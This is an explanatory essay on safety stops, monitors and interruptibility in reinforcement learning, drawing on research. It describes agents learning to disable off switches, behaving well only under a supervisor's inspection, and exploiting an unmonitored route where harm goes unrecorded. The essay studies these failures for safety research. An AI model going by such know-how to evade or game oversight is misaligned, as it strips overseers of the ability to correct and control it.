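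A learner that overrates an action normally corrects the mistake by trying the action and getting less reward than it expected. *For SALE* (2023), a paper on networks that estimate values, calls the estimate for a state and action missing from the data "effectively a guess". It adds that researchers don't usually worry about such guesses when the agent collects its own data. They worry about them in *offline* reinforcement learning, where the agent has only a fixed set of records. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls the resulting mistakes *extrapolation error* and relates their size to how much similar data the learner has. Bista writes that exploring can make an online agent unsafe, while an offline agent can be unsafe because it can't check its extrapolations. An agent trained with safety stops explores freely up to the stop, but it is like an offline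 learner with no records for anything beyond that point.

### Why stopping can help learning

Stops also save training time, because an agent may learn little from the steps that follow a serious mistake. Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019), in *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, trained a simulated agent to balance a pendulum upright. Without stops, it spun the pendulum as fast as it could early in training. A simulated cheetah often flipped onto its back and scooted along instead of running. When the researchers ended each episode once the agent left the range of positions and speeds seen in good runs, both agents learned faster and more reliably, and the cheetah's final policies were better.

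Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ESPO*, found a similar benefit in training language models on mathematics. At each token, their program measures how much less probable the chosen token was than the most probable one. It keeps a smoothed running score, and when that score is high compared with the estimated value of continuing, it ends the attempt and counts it as a failure. A model with seven billion parameters trained this way averaged 73.2% accuracy on three benchmarks, compared with 71.2% using PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, and training used about 22% fewer tokens.

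The gain depended on which attempts the program stopped. On the AIME 2024 competition, the model scored 46.3% with this rule and 45.3% with ordinary PPO, but 42.4% when the program stopped attempts at random at a similar rate. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their rule also ends some attempts that would have recovered. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025) reports gains from cutting off attempts that have gone wrong, but also that too strict a rule suppresses early exploration.

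### What stopping costs relative to an expert

Ainsworth and colleagues also worked out how much reward an agent can lose because of the stops. They assume an expert who can already do the task, though not necessarily in the best way. A supervisor allows a set of states Ŝ and presses an emergency stop whenever the agent leaves it. The agent therefore learns in a modified decision process:

- If a move leads to a state in Ŝ, its probability and reward are the same as before.
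- All moves out of Ŝ lead to a single end state, with no reward for the move or afterwards.

Every reward is between 0 and 1, so losing all further reward is the worst outcome possible and the stop needs no extra penalty.

Let h(s) be the probability that the expert visits state s at least once in an episode. The first theorem covers a supervisor who removes only states that the expert never visits, those with h(s) = 0. The best policy in the modified process then earns at least as much in the original process as the expert does. The proof has three steps:

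1. The expert never leaves Ŝ, so it earns the same in both processes.
2. The best policy for the modified process earns at least as much there as the expert.
3. Without the stops, that policy earns at least as much as with them, because the runs that would have stopped now continue and no reward is negative.

The third step fails if harm counts as negative reward, as it does after m. The first two steps still guarantee that an agent with the monitor can match the expert, but an agent without it could do worse.

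The comparison with the expert is also weaker than it may sound. An expert who always takes route A never visits m, so removing m loses nothing relative to that expert. But without the monitor, route B is worth 0.54 more than route A, and an agent that always stops at m cannot discover this.

The second theorem allows the supervisor to remove states that the expert sometimes visits. If J(expert) is the expert's expected reward per episode, J(agent) is that of the best policy learned with the stops, and H is the number of steps in an episode, then

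J(expert) − J(agent) ≤ H × Σ h(s)

where the sum runs over the removed states. An expert's run is affected only if it enters a removed state, and the probability of this is at most Σ h(s). Such a run loses at most H, the highest reward possible in an episode. If an episode has 100 steps and the visiting probabilities add up to 0.01, the loss is at most 100 × 0.01 = 1. An expert who earns 60 per episode would therefore set a floor of 59 for the best policy learned with the stops.

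The true loss is often smaller than the bound. If the expert takes a detour in one episode out of 100 and passes through five removed states, the sum is 0.05 and the bound is 5, but the loss can't exceed 1 because only 1% of episodes are affected. The bound also assumes that every affected episode would have earned the maximum reward, but Ainsworth and colleagues point out that a sensible expert's rare detours tend to earn little.

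In exchange for this loss, the agent has fewer states to explore. One cited learning guarantee limits the reward lost during learning to a sum of two terms. The term that grows faster with the number of states is proportional to the square of that number, so halving the number of states cuts that term to a quarter. The agent gets this benefit only once, while any loss from the missing states recurs in every later episode.

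They tested this on a version of FrozenLake, in which an agent crosses a slippery grid with holes in the ice. They removed the half of the states that the best policy was least likely to visit. Two standard learning algorithms then learned much faster and performed only slightly worse in the end. Ending episodes early had an advantage in this game because an agent that fell into a hole had only a 1% chance per attempt of getting out and would otherwise have spent most of the episode there. In a separate test, they removed too many states, including some that the agent needed to reach the goal, and performance fell more sharply.

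Ainsworth and colleagues suggest training with stops first and then continuing in the full environment, which would give the agent the experience it missed. That is easy in a game but risky when the stops exist to prevent harm.

### Early termination and limited state visitation

In a *constrained* decision process, the agent has to maximise reward while keeping its total safety cost below a limit. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) turns this into an ordinary problem by ending the episode as soon as the agent exceeds the limit and giving it a fixed final reward, r_e. Unlike the monitor at m, this rule takes effect only after a violation.

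They prove that both problems have the same best policy if r_e is low enough. For a given start, the condition is

r_e < (best total reward without a violation) − (most reward obtainable up to a violation)

If the best safe policy earns 30 and a reckless one could collect 45 before breaking the limit, r_e has to be below −15. Otherwise the reckless policy would earn at least as much. The robot that could drive to either a charger or a ledge needed a penalty of more than 9 for the same reason. A very low r_e satisfies the condition, but in the paper's experiments lower values made the agents more cautious and reduced their reward.

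The proof assumes a deterministic environment, in which each action always has the same result, so it doesn't cover route B, where reaching m depends on chance. With a very low r_e, an agent in a random environment would avoid any policy with even a tiny chance of a violation. The constrained problem might allow such a policy, because it limits only the average cost.

Sun and colleagues also compare how much reward an agent may lose while learning with and without early termination. If S is the number of states and S_c the number of forbidden ones, the worst-case loss without early termination is larger by a factor of at least

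S / (S − S_c + 1)

With 1,000 states, of which 400 are forbidden, this is 1,000/601, or about 1.7. With 900 forbidden states it is about 9.9. The result assumes that an agent that enters a forbidden state can never return to the permitted ones, so early termination doesn't deprive it of any chance to learn to recover. A robot that can stand up after a fall doesn't meet this assumption.

Their experiments also revealed a drawback, which they call *limited state visitation*. They placed a randomly moving agent in the centre of a map with strips of lava. The agent wandered widely when the lava had no effect, but explored a much smaller area when touching lava ended the episode. A learning agent in this position gets plenty of practice near the start and little near the goal.

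In a maze of this kind, the standard algorithm TD3 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts on each of two levels, one easy and one hard. Sun and colleagues then added a *context model*, a small network that summarises the agent's last few steps, which they hoped would help it generalise to unfamiliar states. This raised the result to 10 of 10 on the easy level and 8 of 10 on the hard one. The context model also improved TD3 greatly when every episode started in the centre, the condition that gave the agent the narrowest experience. Both learners trained with early termination in these comparisons, so the results don't measure how much early termination harms learning. In three simulated walking and hopping tasks that were run with and without early termination, both learners succeeded only with it.

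Changing where episodes start can partly make up for the agent's limited visits to some states. *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions* (2025) reports faster learning when more episodes start in states from which many actions lead to termination. The agent then gets more experience near the boundary but still none beyond it.

### Letting a robot continue after a collision

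The effect of missing experience is hard to separate from the effect of wrong values, because a stop usually causes both. In developing ReBound, Honda and colleagues changed the value recorded at a collision. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) left that value alone and changed what happened after the collision.

In one study, simulated robots were trained to drive to a goal among obstacles using a laser scanner. They received a reward of 10 for reaching the goal, −10 for a collision, and small rewards for progress. Usually, the first collision ends the episode and the next episode begins in a new position. In the study's modified arrangement, the robot stayed where it was after the first collision and kept trying to reach the same goal, and only a second collision ended the episode. Both arrangements set the terminal flag to 1 at every collision, so the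 learning target for that step was always −10.

For each arrangement, the researchers trained ten robots with different random seeds and tested each robot on 50 navigation tasks, counting any collision as a failure.

| | One collision per episode | Two collisions per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate in the training scenes | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Success rate in unseen scenes | 0.74 | 0.80 |

The two arrangements used the same network, rewards and number of training steps, so the difference comes from the data. The robots that could continue also learned faster, reaching success rates of 50%, 70% and 80% at least 36.7% earlier. The final improvements are modest, and their size is somewhat uncertain with ten training runs, but the researchers found that learning was also faster in a second simulator.

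Allowing more collisions per episode did not always help, and robots with a limit of 50 did worse than those stopped after one. In a version that screened out repeated collisions with nearly the same heading, about 94% of the collisions under the limit of 50 were such repeats, so most of the extra experience came from robots pushing against the same obstacle.

The study provides more evidence about practice near obstacles than about recovery. The program left the first step after a collision out of the training data unless that step caused another collision, so the data on getting away from an obstacle contain only failures. This omission matters little here, because the program marked every collision as terminal and the tests ended at the first contact. But a robot that had to free itself in use would need the omitted steps.

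### When the missing experience matters

An agent may never need experience beyond the stop if a reliable monitor always keeps it from going there. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a *safety filter*, which replaces unsafe actions much as a post-shield does. The paper's perfect filter intervenes only when an action could take the agent out of the largest region in which it can stay safe indefinitely. An agent that learns the best policy behind this filter earns as much reward as the best safe policy, as long as the same filter stays in place.

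A perfect filter would never need a safety stop, because the agent always has a safe action available within the safe region. By this standard, if a run starts safely but still ends in a stop, the monitor must have either wrongly ruled out a safe action or earlier let the agent leave the region. Oh and colleagues note that an overly restrictive safe region can reduce the reward the agent can reach.

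The result also no longer applies if the developers remove the filter. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained teams of three simulated robots with a safety filter and then tested them without it. The table shows the share of test episodes with a collision, including tests with teams of more than three robots.

| Training method | 3 robots, 4 obstacles | 16 robots, 2 obstacles |
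|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic (SAC) | 98.3% | 100% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 8.0% | 100% |
| SAC with added near-collision states | 0% | 13.0% |
| Implicit Q-learning with added near-collision states | 0% | 7.0% |

Gadipudi and colleagues give two explanations for the collisions. The first is that when the filter corrects an unsafe action, the learner may credit the good outcome to the action it proposed. Implicit Q-learning avoids this by learning only from the actions the robots carried out, which accounts for its much lower collision rate in the smaller team. The second explanation is that the filter kept near-collision states out of the data. In crowded scenes, both methods still collided in every episode.

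To fill this gap, the researchers generated artificial states in which robots were about to collide, so no robot had to enter them. They computed the action the filter would take in each state and trained the agents to imitate it. A monitor that can only end the episode doesn't provide actions to imitate, so at m the developers would need another source of good actions, such as a recovery policy.

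Even with a monitor still running, the agent can also end up beyond the old boundary, in states where it has never acted. Developers might relax the safety limit after training, or the monitor might miss a danger. If the monitor failed to detect m in one in ten cases, 2% of the runs on route B would continue from m, where the agent had no practice.

No monitor can prevent every fall, so a robot may need to know how to recover from one. Developers often end a training episode when a robot's body drops too low, but *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) drops this rule because its robot has to learn how to fall and get up. *Robust and Generalized Humanoid Motion Tracking* (2026) keeps the rule for most simulated robots but gives about 15% of them three seconds to recover. With this recovery training, the robot succeeded in 90.1% of movements involving contact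 with the ground, such as crawling and kneeling, compared with 70.5% without it. On movements from the motion-capture data, the figures were almost the same, at 98.3% and 98.4%. The benefit therefore appeared only in movements that resemble the situations where training episodes usually end. It can't all be attributed to longer episodes, because the recovery training also included random starting poses and an upward pull that helped the robots stand.

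A permanent monitor can also keep the agent from learning the best route, if that route passes through states where the monitor stops runs. Sun and colleagues describe a map on which the agent starts inside a ring of forbidden ground and the safety budget allows one crossing. If every contact with the ring ends the episode, the agent never learns how to behave outside it, even though the original task permits the crossing. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (2023) gives a condition for when a supervisor's restrictions still let the learner find the true best values. The condition applies to deterministic environments whose workings are already known, so the developers of the two-route agent can't use it to check whether stopping every run at m keeps the agent from finding a better route.

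## Which learning algorithms come to avoid being stopped

An agent that loses reward whenever someone stops it may learn to avoid being stopped, which developers sometimes want and sometimes don't. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside, which is the more important job. It rains half the time, and when it rains a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Ignoring discounting, going outside is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, which is less than 0.6, so the robot learns to stay indoors even though the designers only meant to keep it dry. An agent in this position might also learn to disable the stop button if it can reach it.

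### Interruptions that change the agent's action

Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. A function I(s) between 0 and 1 expresses whether state s calls for an interruption, and an *interruption policy* supplies the actions during it, such as stepping back from a cliff. The agent follows the interruption policy with probability θ × I(s) and its own policy otherwise. After an interruption, the run continues from the state the agent has reached.

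They call the agent's own policy *safely interruptible* if it still approaches the best policy for a world without interruptions. For every rule about when to interrupt and every interruption policy, there must be some schedule for raising θ towards 1 under which this holds. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives a simpler description, that in the long run the agent learns a policy of the same value whether or not people interrupt its training. In the terms used so far, the agent learns the value without the monitor.

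To see which algorithms qualify, suppose that runs on route B no longer end at m. Instead, a technician overrides the agent there in three out of four runs, chosen at random, and turns it back, which earns 1. In the other runs the agent carries on and earns 5.2 on average. For the step into m, which has no reward of its own, the two learning targets are

Q-learning: 0 + max(5.2, 1) = 5.2

Sarsa: 0 + 1 = 1 if the technician steps in, and 0 + 5.2 = 5.2 if not

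Q-learning uses the value of the best action at m, whatever the technician did there, so it values route B at 8 + 0.2 × 5.2 = 9.04. Sarsa uses the value of the action actually taken at m, which averages 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5.2 = 2.05, so it values route B at 8 + 0.2 × 2.05 = 8.41. Route A yields 8.5, so the Sarsa agent switches to A and no longer meets the technician.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and ordinary Sarsa is not. Their modified version, Safe Sarsa, draws the next action in the target from the agent's own policy, even if the agent then takes a different action. Once the agent's policy has settled on carrying on, this restores the target of 5.2 at m. El Mhamdi and colleagues distinguish the two algorithms by whether the learning rule is *neutral*, meaning that neither the update nor the recorded step depends on the interruptions, given the state,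 the action and the current value estimates. Q-learning meets this condition because it records only the state, the action, the reward and the next state. Sarsa does not, because it also records the next action, which the technician may have chosen.

The proofs need the agent to keep trying every action in every state. If the technician always stepped in at m, Q-learning's estimate would again be a guess. Orseau and Armstrong therefore keep θ below 1 during learning. They stress that θ is the chance that the agent obeys once someone has pressed the button, not the chance that someone presses it. One of their schedules sets θ = 1 − c/log t after t steps, where c is a constant of at most 1. With c = 1, after a million steps the agent would still ignore about 7% of the presses. A smaller c makes the agent more obedient but gives it less experience of what the interruptions prevent.

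El Mhamdi and colleagues note that such slow schedules guard against the worst case, an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, so θ could probably rise faster in practice. But a monitor that objects every time the agent reaches m creates that worst case, at least in m, the one state that matters here.

Safe interruptibility for one agent also doesn't carry over to several. El Mhamdi and colleagues give an example in which two self-driving cars share a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over to brake, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car learns to prevent the braking by following too closely, because the small penalty for doing so is less than the reward it would lose by being slowed. They show that if the cars can detect interruptions, removing certain steps from their records solves the problem.

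### Stops that end the episode

A safety stop differs from these interruptions because it ends the run. If the stop is logged as terminal, Q-learning values route B at 8, as before, and chooses route A. It has then learned to avoid the monitor, even though there is a proof that Q-learning is safely interruptible.

The proof is valid, but its conditions no longer hold because the data depend on the interruptions. For the same state and action, the recorded step has a terminal flag if the monitor is on and none if it is off. The warehouse robot has the same problem. As long as its records show the shutdown as something that happens outdoors, Q-learning will also assign a value of 0.5 to going outside. Recording the stop as a truncation removes the incentive to avoid being stopped, but the learner must then bootstrap from a state it has never acted in.

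A policy gradient reaches the same result through the returns, with no need for a flag. Suppose the agent takes each route half the time, so its average return is 0.5 × 8.5 + 0.5 × 8 = 8.25. A run on route A comes out 0.25 above average. On route B, four runs in five finish 1.75 above average, and the fifth stops at m and ends 8.25 below it. The average for B is

0.8 × 1.75 + 0.2 × (−8.25) = 1.4 − 1.65 = −0.25

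Each update therefore makes route A a little more likely. If the runs had continued through m, B's return would have been 0.27 above average, and the updates would have made B more likely instead. The stop also lowers the return for every earlier choice in the same run, so in a longer task the agent may learn to avoid harmless actions that happened to precede stops. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a policy can easily be made safely interruptible.

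### What each algorithm converges to

Langlois and Everitt (2021) answer part of that question in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. They define a *modified-action Markov decision process*, an ordinary Markov decision process plus a function P_A(a | π, s) that gives the probability that action a takes place in state s when the agent's policy is π. The function can represent a supervisor's override, a safety filter or a damaged motor. Because it takes the whole policy as input, it can also represent a supervisor who inspects how the agent would act in other states before letting it proceed.

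In an ordinary decision process, several definitions of the best policy agree. Once something modifies the actions, they come apart:

- Methods that score whole policies by total reward, such as evolution strategies, find the policy that earns the most with the modifications in place.
- Q-learning converges to the best policy for the unmodified process.
- *Virtual Sarsa*, which draws the next action from the agent's own policy as Safe Sarsa does, converges to the same policy as Q-learning.
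- *Empirical Sarsa*, which uses the action that took place, allows for modifications at later steps but not at the present one. Sometimes no policy satisfies its equations, and the convergence proof covers only the cases where one does.

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways an agent can avoid modification. It can steer towards states where the supervisor interferes less, for example by disabling an off switch, or it can shape its policy so that the supervisor has no reason to interfere now. Total-reward methods have an incentive to do both. Empirical Sarsa has an incentive to do only the first, while Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa have an incentive to do neither.

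The test used a small task where an agent chooses whether to do a job in simulation or for real. In simulation, completing the job earns 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1. For real, the same actions earn 2 and 3. Before the agent acts for real, a supervisor simulates its policy and, if the simulated agent exploits the flaw, forces the agent to abort, which earns −3. In 10% of episodes the agent gets the setting it didn't choose, so it experiences both. The last column follows from these rules, without further exploration.

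| Algorithm | Chosen setting | In simulation | For real | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

All 100 training runs of each algorithm ended with these policies. Evolution strategies earned the most reward by behaving well only where the supervisor was looking. Q-learning kept triggering the abort, and Langlois and Everitt argue that it is one of the preferable algorithms for this reason, because the supervisor can see from its failures that the reward is flawed.

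Whether an algorithm learns to avoid being stopped depends on the objective it satisfies in the long run. Leike and colleagues (2017) gave an earlier explanation, that *off-policy* algorithms, which can learn about one policy while following another, ignore interruptions, and *on-policy* algorithms, which learn about the policy they follow, don't. This fits Q-learning and ordinary Sarsa. But Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and ends up behaving like Q-learning, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are both on-policy and behave differently from each other. For Virtual Sarsa and Empirical Sarsa, the objective depends on which next action the program puts into the target.

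Algorithms that ignore a supervisor's overrides have the drawback of also ignoring damage to the agent's control over its own actions. In one of two grid worlds adapted from Leike and colleagues, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left an off switch alone, as intended, whereas Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled it. In the other, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank it, and the other two didn't.

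Developers can change the outcome without changing the algorithm. Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning would avoid the whisky if the log recorded the action the agent chose instead of the one that took place, because the interference would then look like part of the environment. The same edit at m would make Q-learning avoid the technician. If every run were logged as "carry on", that action would earn 1 in three-quarters of runs and 5.2 in the rest. The average is 2.05, the same value that led the Sarsa agent to choose route A. A terminal flag has a similar effect, since it also records the supervisor's decision as a fact about the task.

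### Training an agent to avoid interventions

Other researchers want the agent to avoid interventions, because they plan to remove the monitor and need an agent that no longer requires it. *SAILR*, the method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021), does this with an ordinary learning algorithm. Its monitor has a recovery policy and an estimate of risk, the discounted probability of harm if the agent takes a given action and the recovery policy controls everything after it. The monitor steps in if

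(risk of the agent's action) − (risk of the recovery policy's action) > η

where η is a small threshold. If the agent's action has a risk of 0.08, the recovery policy's has 0.03 and η is 0.02, the recovery policy takes over. If every action has a risk of 0.9, the monitor does nothing, because taking over wouldn't help. A monitor with a fixed limit on risk would stop the run there.

The recovery policy keeps the real robot safe, but the learner's record ends at the takeover. The record contains the action the agent proposed, a reward of −1 and an end state with no further reward. Harm also leads to an end state but gives a reward of 0, so in training an intervention gives a lower reward than the accident it prevents.

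The paper proves that the best policy for this altered task never triggers an intervention. The argument is short if ordinary rewards are never negative. In any state where the monitor would block an action, it would allow at least one other. An agent about to lose 1 could instead choose only allowed actions from then on and end up with at least 0.

A policy trained this way can then run without the monitor. If the learner finds the best policy for the altered task, its return is at most 2P/(1 − γ) below that of any comparison policy, where P is the discounted probability that the comparison policy would have triggered an intervention. With γ = 0.99 and P = 0.01, the shortfall is at most 2, out of a maximum possible return of 100. If the risk estimates are suitably cautious, the probability of harm exceeds the estimated risk of the recovery policy by at most η/(1 − γ), where η is the threshold.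 With the same γ, an η of 0.001 allows up to 10 percentage points of extra risk, so this guarantee is only useful when the threshold is very small.

The proof that the agent avoids interventions fails at a safety stop, where the monitor accepts no action. The paper acknowledges that under such a rule the best policy may still run into interventions, however large the penalty, because earlier rewards can make up for it. If route A were worth only 6 and the penalty at m were 1, route B would be worth 8 − 0.2 = 7.8, so the agent would choose B and still be stopped in a fifth of its runs. The penalty would have to exceed 10 for the agent to choose A.

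In one of the experiments, a simulated cheetah had to run fast while keeping one part of its body within a range of heights. When a monitor checked only the predicted height after the next action, the agent never broke the limit in training but was consistently unsafe once the monitor was removed. The likely explanation, according to the paper, is that this monitor sometimes left the agent no acceptable action. Agents trained with a monitor that planned several steps ahead stayed safe without it. Both versions had far fewer violations in training than methods that limit the average cost. The comparison supports the explanation but doesn't settle it, because it used eight training runs per method and the monitors also differed in other ways.

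SAILR's learner receives the task's reward. Pronovost and colleagues study a harder case in which the learner gets −1 for each emergency stop and 0 otherwise. Its only information about the task comes from these stops and an existing policy. An earlier method, RLIF (Luo and colleagues, 2024), trains on this penalty alone. Route A is then worth 0 and route B is worth −0.2, so the agent would choose A even if A accomplished nothing.

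In Pronovost and colleagues' lunar lander, the supervisor stopped only fast descents near the ground, and RLIF learned to avoid being stopped by staying away from the ground. They explain that a supervisor's stops rule out some policies and leave a set of policies that trigger no interventions. If the supervisor stops every departure from the best policy, only that policy remains, but if the supervisor stops only one bad action in one state, the set is large and includes many policies that never complete the task.

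Their own method, *Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning* (RIFT), chooses within this set by keeping the agent close to the existing policy. At each step it maximises

−φ(s, a) − ω × (distance between the new policy and the existing one at s)

where φ is the probability of a stop and ω is a small weight, 0.001 in the lander. The simulated supervisor in the table stops actions that are much worse than the best one available, with various defects added. The figures are success rates in tests without the supervisor.

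| Supervisor during training | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts at once | 62% | 99% |
| Reacts 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Overlooks 90% of the steps that call for a stop | 45% | 99% |
| Would stop 80% of successful runs without cause | 47% | 92% |
| Would stop 99% of successful runs without cause | 59% | 61% |

Overlooked mistakes do little harm to RIFT because they only weaken the average penalty. Unwarranted stops do more harm because they also end the run, so the agent never sees what would have happened next.

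RIFT's advantage depends on the policy it starts from. When Pronovost and colleagues started from a policy that had learned only from interventions and succeeded about half the time, RIFT barely changed the policy's success rate. They also simulated every supervisor with a trained policy or a fixed rule, but a person may stop a robot for less consistent reasons.

### Taking control back after an override

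The results on indifference all concern what the agent learns to prefer, and don't show that it will act well when it gets control back. Conrad, Panda and colleagues tested this in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), using a simulated drone that had to reach a destination among ten moving aircraft. Its sensors often lost track of the traffic, so the drone relied on a *recurrent* network, which keeps a memory of past observations.

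The drone learned with PPO, a policy-gradient method, and late in training half of its episodes included an override of 5 to 20 steps. During an override the network kept proposing actions that the drone didn't carry out, so the program left those steps out of the policy update but still used them to update the value estimate. This prevents the program from crediting the drone's proposals with the results of the supervisor's actions. It doesn't by itself make the drone indifferent to overrides, because the returns for earlier steps still include any reward lost during the override. The overrides in this study came at random times, so the drone couldn't avoid them, but it could avoid overrides from a monitor that reacts to danger.

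Conrad and colleagues measured the effect by flying each test twice from the same starting conditions, once with an override and once without. They excluded pairs in which either flight had a collision during the override or within 15 steps after it ended. With an ordinary recurrent network, the drone collided after regaining control in 15% of pairs where the undisturbed flight had no collision, and it failed in 23% of pairs where the undisturbed flight succeeded.

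The drone's memory caused part of the problem. When the researchers copied the memory from an interrupted flight into an undisturbed one, collisions went up by 4.6%, although the drone's position hadn't changed. Erasing the memory when the drone regained control made the problem worse, because this also erased useful information. A single override of 20 steps caused failures in about 48% of pairs, compared with 30% for four overrides of five steps each.

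The remedy was to give the networks the drone's own last proposal and a signal showing whether a supervisor had replaced it. With these inputs, collisions after an override fell to between 4% and 6% and failures to between 7% and 14%, and flights without overrides went as well as before. When a human operator took over, failures dropped from about 65% to between 21% and 25%, but this test had only one participant and 40 flights per network. The simulation was two-dimensional, and Conrad and colleagues say that more training runs would make the results more robust.

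This problem doesn't arise in Orseau and Armstrong's proofs for Q-learning because they assume the agent always observes the full state. An agent that depends on memory can be indifferent to an override and still be worse off after it.

### When each aim makes sense

An agent should be indifferent to interruptions that teach it nothing useful, such as rain in the warehouse, a lost radio link, or an operator needing the robot elsewhere. It should also be indifferent to any stop it could prevent by interfering with the monitor or the people who operate it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires that an agent cannot tamper with the means of stopping it, and advises developers to build those means outside the agent's reasoning, with system-level privileges. This precaution is sensible even for an indifferent agent, because indifference holds only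 under the conditions of the proofs.

A drawback of Q-learning is that the agent doesn't try to reduce the number of stops. If it values route B at 9.04, it will keep taking that route while the monitor is on and collect 8 per run, when it could have collected 8.5.

Learning to avoid stops makes sense when a stop reflects an avoidable mistake and the agent can prevent the stop only by behaving better. It is especially useful if the monitor will later be removed or if the reward leaves out the harm. The learner also needs some information about the task besides the stops, or it may learn to do nothing. If a robot can be stopped by both a monitor and radio failures, the log has to record the cause of each stop so that the program can penalise the monitor's stops and bootstrap past the radio failures.

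At m, there is no guarantee that the agent will be indifferent to being stopped, or that it will avoid it. Proving that it is indifferent would require sometimes letting the agent continue from m, and proving that it will avoid being stopped would require the monitor to accept at least one action there.

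## Avoiding harm or avoiding monitored situations

A good monitor stops runs where harm is likely, so an agent that has learned to avoid being stopped can look as though it has learned to avoid harm. If the monitor always steps in before the harm occurs, the agent's records contain stops but no harm, and its caution might depend on the monitor rather than the danger. The agent can be said to avoid harm only if it would remain cautious around the same danger after someone moved or removed the monitor.

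The argument that it will follow the monitor has three premises:

1. Training lowers the agent's return when the monitor stops a run, either through a penalty or through the loss of later rewards.
2. Stops and harm coincide only as far as the monitor is accurate and covers every route the agent can take.
3. Where they come apart and the reward leaves out the harm, the agent earns more by avoiding stops than by avoiding harm.

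The first premise depends on the training design. It holds if the program marks stops as terminal and the lost rewards would have been positive, or if the penalty is large enough.

### What false alarms and misses teach

The second premise is about the monitor's mistakes. Each run falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the monitor stops it and whether harm follows, or would have followed without the stop.

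| | Harm | No harm |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor stops the run | Correct stop: the agent learns to avoid something dangerous | False alarm: the agent learns to avoid something harmless |
| Run continues | Miss: the agent learns that something dangerous pays | Ordinary run: the agent learns what the task pays |

If the reward doesn't reflect harm, the agent can tell whether an episode was stopped but not whether it was harmful. A correct stop and a false alarm produce the same record, and so do a harmful episode that was missed and an ordinary one.

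At m, 180 of the 200 stops in 1,000 runs are false alarms. A perfect monitor would stop only 20 runs and let the other 180 earn their reward of 8, so route B would be worth 8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 8 = 9.44. With the actual monitor, the learner values B at 8 and takes route A, which is worth 8.5. The false alarms do no harm, but they reduce the learner's average reward by 0.94 per run.

Misses are more dangerous, especially if they follow a pattern. If a monitor overlooks one loose wheel in ten at random, the agent can't seek out the runs where this will happen, and the misses only reduce the average reward it loses to stops. But if the monitor never watches a certain corridor, the agent can learn to use that corridor.

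### An unmonitored route

Suppose the agent in the two-route example can also take route C, which the monitor doesn't cover. Every run on C has a recorded reward of 9. One run in ten also does damage that costs 20, but nobody records it. The true value of C is therefore

9 − 0.1 × 20 = 7

The table shows what happens in 1,000 runs on each route with the monitor on.

| Route | Correct stops | False alarms | Misses | Ordinary runs | Recorded average | True average |
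|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| B | 20 | 180 | 0 | 800 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 100 | 900 | 9 | 7 |

The learner sees only the recorded averages, so it picks C, the worst of the three.

The developers would not notice the problem from the usual safety figures. If the agent switched from B to C, the share of stopped runs would fall from 20% to zero, just as it would if the agent switched to A. The monitor would also seem more accurate, because it makes the right decision in 820 of 1,000 runs on B and 900 of 1,000 on C, even though the number of harmful runs rises from 0 to 100.

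A larger penalty for stops doesn't help, because C has no stops to penalise. A penalty of 20 lowers B from 8 to 4 and leaves C half a point ahead of A. With other rewards, a penalty can make the agent choose the unmonitored route. If A had a reward of 6 and C had a recorded reward of 7.5, the agent would choose B at 8 and do no harm. A penalty of 5 would lower B to 7, and the agent would switch to C.

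Extending the monitor to stop all of C's harmful runs, and only those, would lower C's recorded value to 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and the agent would pick A. Stopping only some of the harmful runs may not lower C's value enough to change the agent's choice.

| Share of C's harmful runs stopped | Recorded value of C | True value of C | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.00 | 7.00 | C |
| 50% | 8.55 | 7.55 | C |
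| 60% | 8.46 | 7.66 | A |
| 100% | 8.10 | 8.10 | A |

Without a penalty, the agent switches to preferring A when the monitor covers about 56% of the harmful runs. At lower coverage, a penalty can also make the agent prefer A, as long as the monitor covers some of those runs. The penalty has to exceed 1 at 50% coverage and 41 at 10% coverage.

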